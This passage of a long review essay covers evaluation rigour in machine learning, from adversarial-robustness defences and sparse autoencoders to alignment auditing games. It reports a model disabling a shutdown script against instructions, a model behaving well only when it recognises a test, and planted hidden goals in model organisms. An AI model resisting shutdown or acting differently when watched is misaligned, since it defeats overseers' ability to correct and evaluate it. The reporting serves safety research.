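Researchers responded with stricter evaluation norms. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wanted every paper to state its threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argued, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also told researchers to try as hard as they could to break their own defences, report the defences' accuracy on ordinary images, and release their code and trained networks. In the 2018 re-evaluation, rebuilding the defences had taken five times as long as testing them.

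Some of their checks resemble the randomisation test. For example, if an attacker can change an image without limit, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If it stays higher, the evaluation is probably broken, because no real defence could withstand such an attack.

Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that it became a trend to treat a similar list, five warning signs from the 2018 paper, as a sufficient test, so that a defence with none of them seemed sound. The 2018 paper had said that the signs might not cover every case.

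*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a better safeguard, planting known failures in a defence to see whether the evaluation finds them. If the evaluation misses them, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### How rewarding output selects for poor methods

Nobody needs to be dishonest for weak methods to spread. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a certain power, the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and puts a certain effort into avoiding false positives. Effort makes the work more reliable but slower:

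false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, the oldest lab in a random sample of ten closes. Then, in another random sample of ten, the lab with the most accumulated rewards founds a new lab, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small changes.

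All labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, on a scale from 1 to 100. Putting these numbers into the formulas shows what a lab gains by cutting corners:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study each round | 63% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies of new hypotheses with a positive result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | about 8 | 68 |
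| Share of those papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, so more new labs copy it. When Smaldino and McElreath kept statistical power fixed in their model and let effort change, average effort fell and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

They then tried to stop the decline with replication. Labs could always publish a replication, for half the reward of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum. Some careless labs were never checked, and those did best.

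*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the simulation from its written description, which revealed a coding error. Labs in the original program always used the initial replication rate instead of their own. With the error fixed, labs first shift to quick, careless replications until nearly all studies are replications, then return to careless new research. The original conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction.

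The model shows that this process could happen, not that it does. In the model, journals can't tell careful work from careless work, and a field whose reviewers can tell the difference would do better. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24% and did not improve over that period, despite decades of appeals for higher power. This fits the model, but it may also be that researchers misunderstood the statistics.

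The simulated labs do face a demanding standard, since methods that produce few papers die out, but it measures the wrong thing. Research on defences had a similar problem. An author who spent another month trying to break their own defence would publish later, and might have nothing left to publish. Incentives are probably only part of the explanation, because showing that a defence works requires ruling out every possible attack, and even careful people can get that wrong.

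### Measurable objectives for language models

Researchers are trying to make language models behave as intended even when users try to make them misbehave. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that ambiguous criteria for success hold this work back, and that researchers should split it into simpler problems with measurable, reproducible results. For image classifiers, public leaderboards eventually tested defences under the same conditions and excluded those that were too obscure to evaluate reliably.

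The paper also predicts that outsiders will overturn fewer defences for language models than they did for image classifiers, though not because the new defences will be better. Large models are expensive to run and thorough tests take a long time, so many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive to check other people's work. If so, a weak defence could last longer than one did in 2018, and a lack of published failures would be poor evidence that a defence works.

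Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Position*, a paper at ICML 2026, why success has become harder to define. An attacker who alters an image succeeds if the change is small and the model mislabels the image, and a computer can check both. But whether a model's answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers often ask another model to judge, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even when the content is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A model that refuses every request is also safe, but it is useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

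Rando and colleagues recommend judging papers by their purpose. A paper that demonstrates a real security problem can be valuable even if nobody can define "harm" exactly, but one that aims at scientific understanding should work on a narrow, well-defined problem. They compare such work to the study of small changes to images, which never matched what real attackers do but gave researchers a shared test. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

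They also discuss the objection that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. They answer that researchers who can't make progress on a narrow, formal problem have little hope with a vaguer one. This is reasonable, but the record on images is discouraging too. That problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though everyone could measure it. The clear objective helped researchers find out that defences had failed, but it didn't lead them to a good one.

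Newer models are harder to attack, which some take as a sign of progress. Rando and colleagues accept that models may have improved against typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. Average scores can hide this difference, so a useful objective has to specify whether it measures resistance to typical attacks or to the strongest ones.

A more general objection is that AI has done very well without much rigour. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the field reached extraordinary capabilities mainly through experiments and performance scores, with limited understanding of why its systems work. This worked because people could see how well the systems performed, as they can with a translation program that nobody understands. An untested explanation or defence, however, may give its users only false confidence, and they may not find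 out until something goes wrong.

### Tests of necessary conditions

The randomisation test and the re-evaluation of defences both checked a necessary condition for the method to work at all. A map that explains what a network learned has to depend on what it learned, and a defence has to hold under the conditions stated in its own paper. Marconi's signal likewise had to arrive. An existence proof, by contrast, doesn't show how often a method fails.

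Tests like these are often easy to run. Randomising a network's weights requires no new data and no agreement on what a perfect explanation would look like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same control for other ways of studying networks, including sparse autoencoders, because many of them also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The 2025 paper calls the control a low bar, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also says that an explanation can pass it and still be uninformative.

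Testing the defences took more effort, mostly because researchers had to rebuild them. The new norm of releasing code reduces that work, but it will help less with large language models, where running the tests is itself expensive.

Passing these tests also depends little on how developed a method is. The plain gradient is the simplest saliency method and makes some of the ugliest maps, but it passed, while the more polished guided methods failed. A comparison based on looks would have favoured the guided methods. Carlini and colleagues likewise wanted critics to test a defence only against its stated threat model, so a team with a crude early defence can make a narrow claim and be judged only on that.

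Guided Backpropagation is a possible example of a good method that such tests would have ruled out. It failed on ordinary images but did well on Yona and Greenfeld's composite images and in Binder and colleagues' blurring experiment. Anyone who abandoned it entirely after 2018 may have given up something useful. The problem was partly that the test required a map to change substantially when part of a network became random, which a good map does not always have to do. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) takes a more careful approach, using the test as one diagnostic among several.

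Re-evaluations of defences carry a similar risk, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explicitly does not claim that the techniques behind failed defences have no merit. At least one dismissed idea later worked. Adversarial training is slow because it must keep producing new altered images for the network, and researchers believed that a much faster way of producing them was ineffective. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that, with a small change, the faster way worked as well as the slower one. It took six minutes to reach a level of robustness that had taken an earlier accelerated method ten hours. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts both this method and standard adversarial training as ideas that people had tried and "incorrectly dismissed".

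The results of the earlier experiments may well have been accurate for the version of the low-compute method they tested. *Fast is better than free* identifies a specific fault in training that could have made that version fail. The mistake was to treat that failure as a reason to give up on the idea.

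## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of what to measure

Researchers who study the inside of language models have no test as plain as the one for defences against altered images, where everyone agreed that a defended network should label the images correctly. One of their most popular tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into parts that people may be able to understand. For more than a year, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by numbers that were easy to compute. When they tried them on practical tasks in 2025, simpler methods mostly did better. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had changed its research direction.

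### From activations to features

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Layers also contain neurons, simple units that each output one number. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study when trying to understand a model, because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

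The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across many neurons), and the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns the activation into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, slightly simplified:

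features: z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features in z)

Here x is the original activation, and training adjusts the W's and b's to make the loss small. In one common design, σ sets every feature below a learned threshold to zero. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second adds λ for each feature in use.

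Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4.1), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4.1. It can also use just the third feature, set to 5, which gives (3, 4) and a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.2 and the one-feature version has a loss of 0.11, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.005, the losses are 0.01 and 0.015, so training favours the exact version.

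Suppose the three directions stand for baseball, Italy and law. The same activation then means either Italian baseball or law, depending on the sparsity penalty the researcher chose. We can't tell from the loss which of them the model was representing.

Real autoencoders are much larger. One that researchers often use with Google's open model Gemma has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active at a time. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent, so they usually give another language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have it write a label.

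### Why a better score was hard to interpret

Fewer active features generally mean a worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore plotted reconstruction error against the number of active features, and counted a new design as progress if it had less error with the same number. They also replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text.

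These were reasonable goals, because a reconstruction that loses most of the activation can't explain much, and one that needs thousands of features at once is no easier to read than the original. The measures were also easy to compute, and nobody had a list of the concepts a model really uses, so results couldn't be checked against one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that earlier work had largely dealt with this problem by using such proxies, which are easy to optimise but do not necessarily track understanding.

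Intermediate values of reconstruction error were hard to interpret. Halving the number of words a speech recognition program gets wrong makes it better for dictation, but it is not obvious what else improves when an autoencoder's reconstruction error is halved. DeepMind's team later wrote that perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but unrealistic, and that it did not know how to tell from a lower error what the tool could do.

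Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the improvements carried over to one use, classifying texts. They used features from eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Sparsity was also a poor guide to usefulness. Less sparse autoencoders made better classifiers, and Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that both more and less sparse ones could control what a model writes.

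So the problem seems to be more the choice of test than its timing. Researchers could have improved the score for another five years without learning whether they were any closer to understanding a model.

### What the 2025 tests found

#### Classifying texts

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. If autoencoder features match real concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets. The senior author, Neel Nanda, leads DeepMind's interpretability team, so the test did not come from hostile outsiders.

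The researchers compared probes built on autoencoder features with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. With hundreds of comparisons, some autoencoder would always win somewhere by luck, so they imagined a practitioner who tries every method on validation data, picks the best one for each dataset and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this practitioner would do better if autoencoder probes were among the options. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without them. Adding the probes also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, where the features should have helped most. When labels were deliberately corrupted, ordinary logistic regression did better than autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

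They then changed the data between training and testing on eight datasets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression again did better overall. One dataset asked whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and the autoencoder had a feature with the label "mentions of living rooms". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this feature scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept its label described.

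An earlier report by other researchers, which used a single dataset and let probes draw on every token in a text, found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the probes use every token, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% after they built a better baseline that could also use every token. Greenberg and Buxton described the same problem in interface research, where a new technique wins because nobody has put as much effort into the old one.

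The experiment is good evidence against using autoencoders for this job, but weaker evidence about whether they find the concepts a model uses, because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a perfect list of those concepts might help a probe only a little. They also found by accident that one feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. When three language models then judged the sentences, their majority vote differed from a quarter of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression could find the same mistakes, but the researchers only looked for them because of what they had seen in the feature.

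#### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders could steer a model, which means changing its activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

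| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the autoencoders on both tests, and prompting the model beat every other method at steering.

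The last two rows suggest that the autoencoder was not solely to blame. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using labelled examples instead of automatic labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A good feature for the concept often existed, but the automatic labels led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to shallow labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen took up this point a year later. They matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, though not to prompting. This corrects the earlier result, but they kept only the features that matched a tag best and had passed a screen for steering ability. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who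 needs a feature for one particular concept may still not find one.

They also suggest that comparing against prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the purpose. A company that wants its model to talk about baseball should just ask it to. But a researcher testing whether the baseball feature is real needs to check whether it has the predicted effect, even if a prompt would have a larger one.

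#### Reading a network that has learned nothing

The third test evaluated the scores rather than the autoencoders. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random parameters. Some of the saliency maps had failed this same randomisation test. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and the score measured how well a model could use the description to tell which highlighted words had really activated the feature.

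In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the reconstruction measures were similar too. In a control that replaced every word with fresh noise each time it appeared, the description scores fell to roughly chance. So the scoring method does measure something, but an untrained network can have it too.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the usual scores did not show. In the random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A description like "the word *living*" is easy to write and check, so it scores highly in either kind of network.

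Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model, and the scores distinguished the trained model from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smallest models, but in larger models the scores often failed to separate the two.

### DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. Looking back in an account published in December 2025, the team thought it had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, which it thought had made learning much slower than necessary. Six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team had cleared some basic hurdles, such as showing that the method worked on large models, but knew little more about whether its main hope was realistic.

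The team learned more when it made predictions that could fail. For example, it expected a classifier built on a few readable features to perform better on changed data, but this turned out to be mostly false. As a result, it gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The team still regarded autoencoders as powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it can recall facts about a person, but it did not think they justified the amount of work the field was putting into them.

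This consequence is milder than dropping the agenda, and more sensible given the evidence. The 2025 tests mostly measured how well autoencoders do when the researcher already knows what to look for. They provided much less evidence about discovery, and the team kept using autoencoders for that purpose.

#### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team now asks its researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and then find a proxy task for it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would change their minds about progress towards the goal. Lowering reconstruction error fails this standard because the team could not name a goal it would bring closer. A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks they know how a model does something can predict what will happen when they change part of the model, and then check.

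The team's other rule is to try simple methods first. Its example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown with a script in its workspace, and sometimes did, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning rather than starting a long study of its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

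#### The test that fell to 0%

The account's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The score was unreliable because the model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical option.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to recognising a test, and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so 8% is not an estimate of the true rate either. Subtracting the direction might also have caused some bad behaviour instead of revealing it, if the direction also contained other concepts. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely but said researchers should check for it.

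A simple steering vector was enough for this. Autoencoders did not beat it, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this sort of steering easier. The example supports work on a model's internals, because a test that looked only at answers had stopped working. It also shows a risk of proxy tasks, since the alignment tests were proxy tasks themselves and produced their best scores when they were measuring the wrong thing.

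#### Two weeks

The team recommends a time limit for open-ended projects and aims for two weeks internally. Researchers can follow their curiosity until then, but afterwards they should look for a proxy task that their findings help with, even one they pick after the fact. If they find none, they may extend the limit once.

The two-week limit is more specific than Lakatos's "for a while". The team applies it to a single line of investigation. A two-week limit on whole research programmes would have ended almost every successful one in the history of science. A researcher who drops a line of investigation after two weeks can try another approach to the same problem, or return to the first one later. The team also says that the limit should be longer where experiments take longer, and that a researcher may continue past it if they decide to do so deliberately.

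A mistake under this rule therefore does little harm to one researcher, but it could do more harm to a field. If everybody adopts the same limit, ideas that need four months before they show anything will rarely get that long, even though nobody decided against them. The team seems aware of this. It grants that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to keep doing it. Its advice is for the researcher on the margin, who it thinks is already too fond of elegant problems. That is a claim about how people in the field spend their time, and the team admits that it finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious work is.

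### Objections from both sides

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on alignment theory, objected to choosing projects by their foreseeable use. He thought that the most important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He also thought that AI had once been an attempt to understand cognition, and that deep learning put this on hold in favour of more legible metrics.

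The history of benchmarks gives this last point some support, though those early decades of trying to understand cognition produced little understanding. Newton and Darwin are also two more examples picked because they succeeded. They show less than Ngo needs, because although neither could have named an application, both spent years checking their ideas against planets, pigeons and barnacles. The DeepMind team asks that a finding make a prediction somebody can check and, separately, that it matter for advanced AI. Newton would have easily met the first requirement, but a curious researcher may reasonably refuse the second.

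Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries them. Ngo later clarified that his complaint was mostly about other parts of the field, which he thought less relevant to solving alignment than DeepMind's work.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the opposite objection. He thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and that the approach had dominated for years because people deferred too much to admired figures. He had left interpretability out of his own 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He deserves some credit for the forecast. But the evidence against autoencoders doesn't count against all work on a model's internals, and a field without such work would have missed results like the correction from 0% to 8%.

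Lindsey's group is probably the most awkward case for the DeepMind team, because it produced what the team considers the best example of pragmatic interpretability without quite following the team's own method. By the DeepMind team's account, the group usually starts with an odd behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group is unusually good at this and that most readers should keep the guardrails.

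That may be true, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Lindsey also wants an objective test before anyone relies on a finding, just later in the research. In Laudan's terms, Lindsey uses the task to decide what to accept, while the DeepMind team also uses it to decide what to pursue. Experienced researchers with a good record can probably manage with the later test, but a new researcher who is lost will find out sooner with the earlier one.

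Defenders of ambitious interpretability, who still want to reverse-engineer whole networks, can also point out that nobody has shown this to be impossible. The DeepMind team agrees and does not ask them to stop. Autoencoder research also continued after one large team cut back. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a new type of autoencoder that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

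### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are readable after all. He had helped find the example that first made superposition popular, and he now thinks it was misread.

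Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in one open language model about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures turn out to have developed in steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure is rough because, as Cammarata says, it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

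Two papers from November 2026 report similar findings by different routes:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a large open model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons allowed another model to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, as against random text. They accept that some neurons really do mix unrelated things.
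- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, which seems arbitrary until one sees that it adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

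The evidence on sparsity is less reassuring across a wider range of models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 286,000 for each token, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, a person would not get through that many. The same group plans to test the 90% figure, which so far rests on Goodfire's own preliminary audits.

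#### What this means for autoencoders

If these results hold up, they seriously weaken one argument for sparse autoencoders. There is little reason to train a second network to separate concepts that are already separate in the neurons, especially as the second network adds errors of its own.

But many autoencoders aren't applied to neurons. Wu and colleagues and Heap and colleagues studied autoencoders for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. On that view, Anthropic's original explanation was wrong about neurons, but autoencoders might still be useful elsewhere.

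Autoencoders also assume that a direction represents a concept and that its length represents how strongly the concept is present. Hewitt (2026) challenges this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by training a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt set out to find such a vector, so the result shows that directions can behave this way, not that they usually do.

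Neurons will also have to be tested on the tasks where autoencoders did poorly, and early results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results are respectable for a method that needs no training. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) goes back to the original reasons for mechanistic interpretability, which included anticipating problems that nobody had yet seen. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not predict it in an unfamiliar situation.

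#### Could somebody have checked earlier?

Two projects in 2023 did, in one sense, test the premise that individual neurons are hard to interpret. For its paper that year, Anthropic had a person rate how interpretable neurons were in a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. A funder who wanted the premise tested before paying for work on autoencoders would have funded it after seeing these results.

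Those results now seem to come from the right test, applied too early. The models were older or very small, and the tools for describing neurons were much worse than the research agents that Tigges and colleagues used. There were already signs that the answer depended on such details. In 2022, Anthropic researchers had changed one component of a small language model and raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, though the change may have hidden other features. The shares of 1.7%, 35% and 90% come from different models and criteria, so they depend as much on how they were measured as on the neurons themselves.

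Two other checks depended less on tools. The first published example of superposition was a circuit in an image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. One check was to look for a second example, which would have been ordinary replication in 2020. Cammarata never saw another one like it and knows of nobody who has published one. The other natural check was whether any later neuron recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that none did.

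The other check was to compare neurons and autoencoders on sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report the first evidence that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Even a crude version of this check, switching off the weak neurons and measuring the change in loss, requires no labels and no judgement about what counts as one concept. Researchers were already doing similar calculations whenever they scored a new autoencoder, so they could probably have included the plain neurons as a baseline in 2024. A good result would have been a reason to keep a few more people working on neurons and to repeat the 2023 ratings when better models and tools came along, though it would not have shown that neurons were readable.

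## Building a progress score for alignment auditing

Researchers also hope that sparse autoencoders and similar tools will help with alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden flaws before its developer releases it. Whether an auditor found the flaw is a much clearer question than whether anybody understands the model. But nobody has a list of a real model's flaws to check the answer against, so when an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something.

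An auditing game avoids this problem by planting the flaw. One team trains a model organism, which is a model with a deliberate flaw, and another team tries to identify the flaw. In a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, the model's hidden goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters, and can have odd preferences. Three of the four human teams discovered the goal.

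People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce and differ in ability, so using them to compare a dozen tools would be impractical. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents, which can start again with no memory of the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this game to develop the agents.

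### Marks's proposal and Ngo's objection

Anthropic's experiment also varied which tools the agents had, and Marks thought this was its most important part. In August 2025 he proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of games:

value of a tool = agent's success rate with the tool − its success rate without it

One of Marks's examples is model diffing, in which researchers compare two versions of a model to see what training changed. They might test a new method by running it on some models and seeing whether the results look right, as people once did with saliency maps. Marks would have them give the method to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned. He thought good results on such a test would probably persuade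 him and his colleagues to use the method on new frontier models.

Richard Ngo, who would object to DeepMind's change of direction a few months later, replied that the problems Marks blamed on the lack of a measure, such as confused junior researchers and a few leading figures who steer the field, are mostly to be expected in a productive science. He argued that junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. Outsiders struggle to enter any fast-moving field, he said, and that would have been no reason to tell Einstein to drop his thought experiments about light beams. He added that good scientists don't need colleagues' approval to know how a project is going, since they get plenty of feedback from reality.

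Ngo is less convincing about the leading figures. He wants junior researchers to disagree with one another and pursue their own ideas, but they need salaries, and funders probably listen to the leading figures. A result that anyone can reproduce gives an unknown researcher evidence to show funders.

His main objection was that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He expected any proxy for alignment designed in advance to be bad. He thought that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they had no idea which numbers would matter.

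Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm and added that badly chosen problems do too, with or without a metric. He therefore thought they disagreed about which metric to use. He was defending the success rate of auditing agents, and Ngo had not said what was wrong with it.

Marks has the stronger argument, though Ngo's suspicion has some merit. Reconstruction error also looked like a sensible measure, so anyone who proposes a new one should expect to defend it. But finding flaws is a more modest goal than explaining how AI systems think, and it is easier to test. Someone who makes metal detectors can compare them by burying objects in a field, without a theory of magnetism. The comparison is useful only if the buried objects resemble the ones people will be looking for.

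### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, made much the same point in reply to Marks. He thought that building good model organisms was the hard part and provided most of the value, while the auditing agents mattered much less. He expected most methods to succeed on a given test model almost always or almost never. He therefore thought researchers should look for test models on which existing methods fail, and for tools that obviously help on those models. He considered a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% much less important.

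Marks agreed that the test models were the harder part, and estimated that the one in Anthropic's game had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He guessed that building another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. But he wanted the agents too, because they let one researcher repeat a game several times during a project. He also took small differences in the score more seriously than Roger did.

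Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but his largest concern was that the test models would differ from the misaligned systems he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping an aim secret, so an auditor can do very well just by prompting them in many ways. Greenblatt doesn't expect such prompting to work on those misaligned systems. If he is right, researchers could spend years improving tools that would fail on the systems they were needed for.

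Marks raised a similar worry in his original proposal. He wanted some games to use flaws that had arisen by accident, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Researchers could use the problems people found after release as the answer key and test whether an agent would have found them beforehand. The key may leave out flaws that nobody has noticed yet, though.

### What AuditBench found

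In August 2025 Marks had one good game for open-ended audits. By March 2026 he and others had built 56 test models, which they describe in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For instance, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

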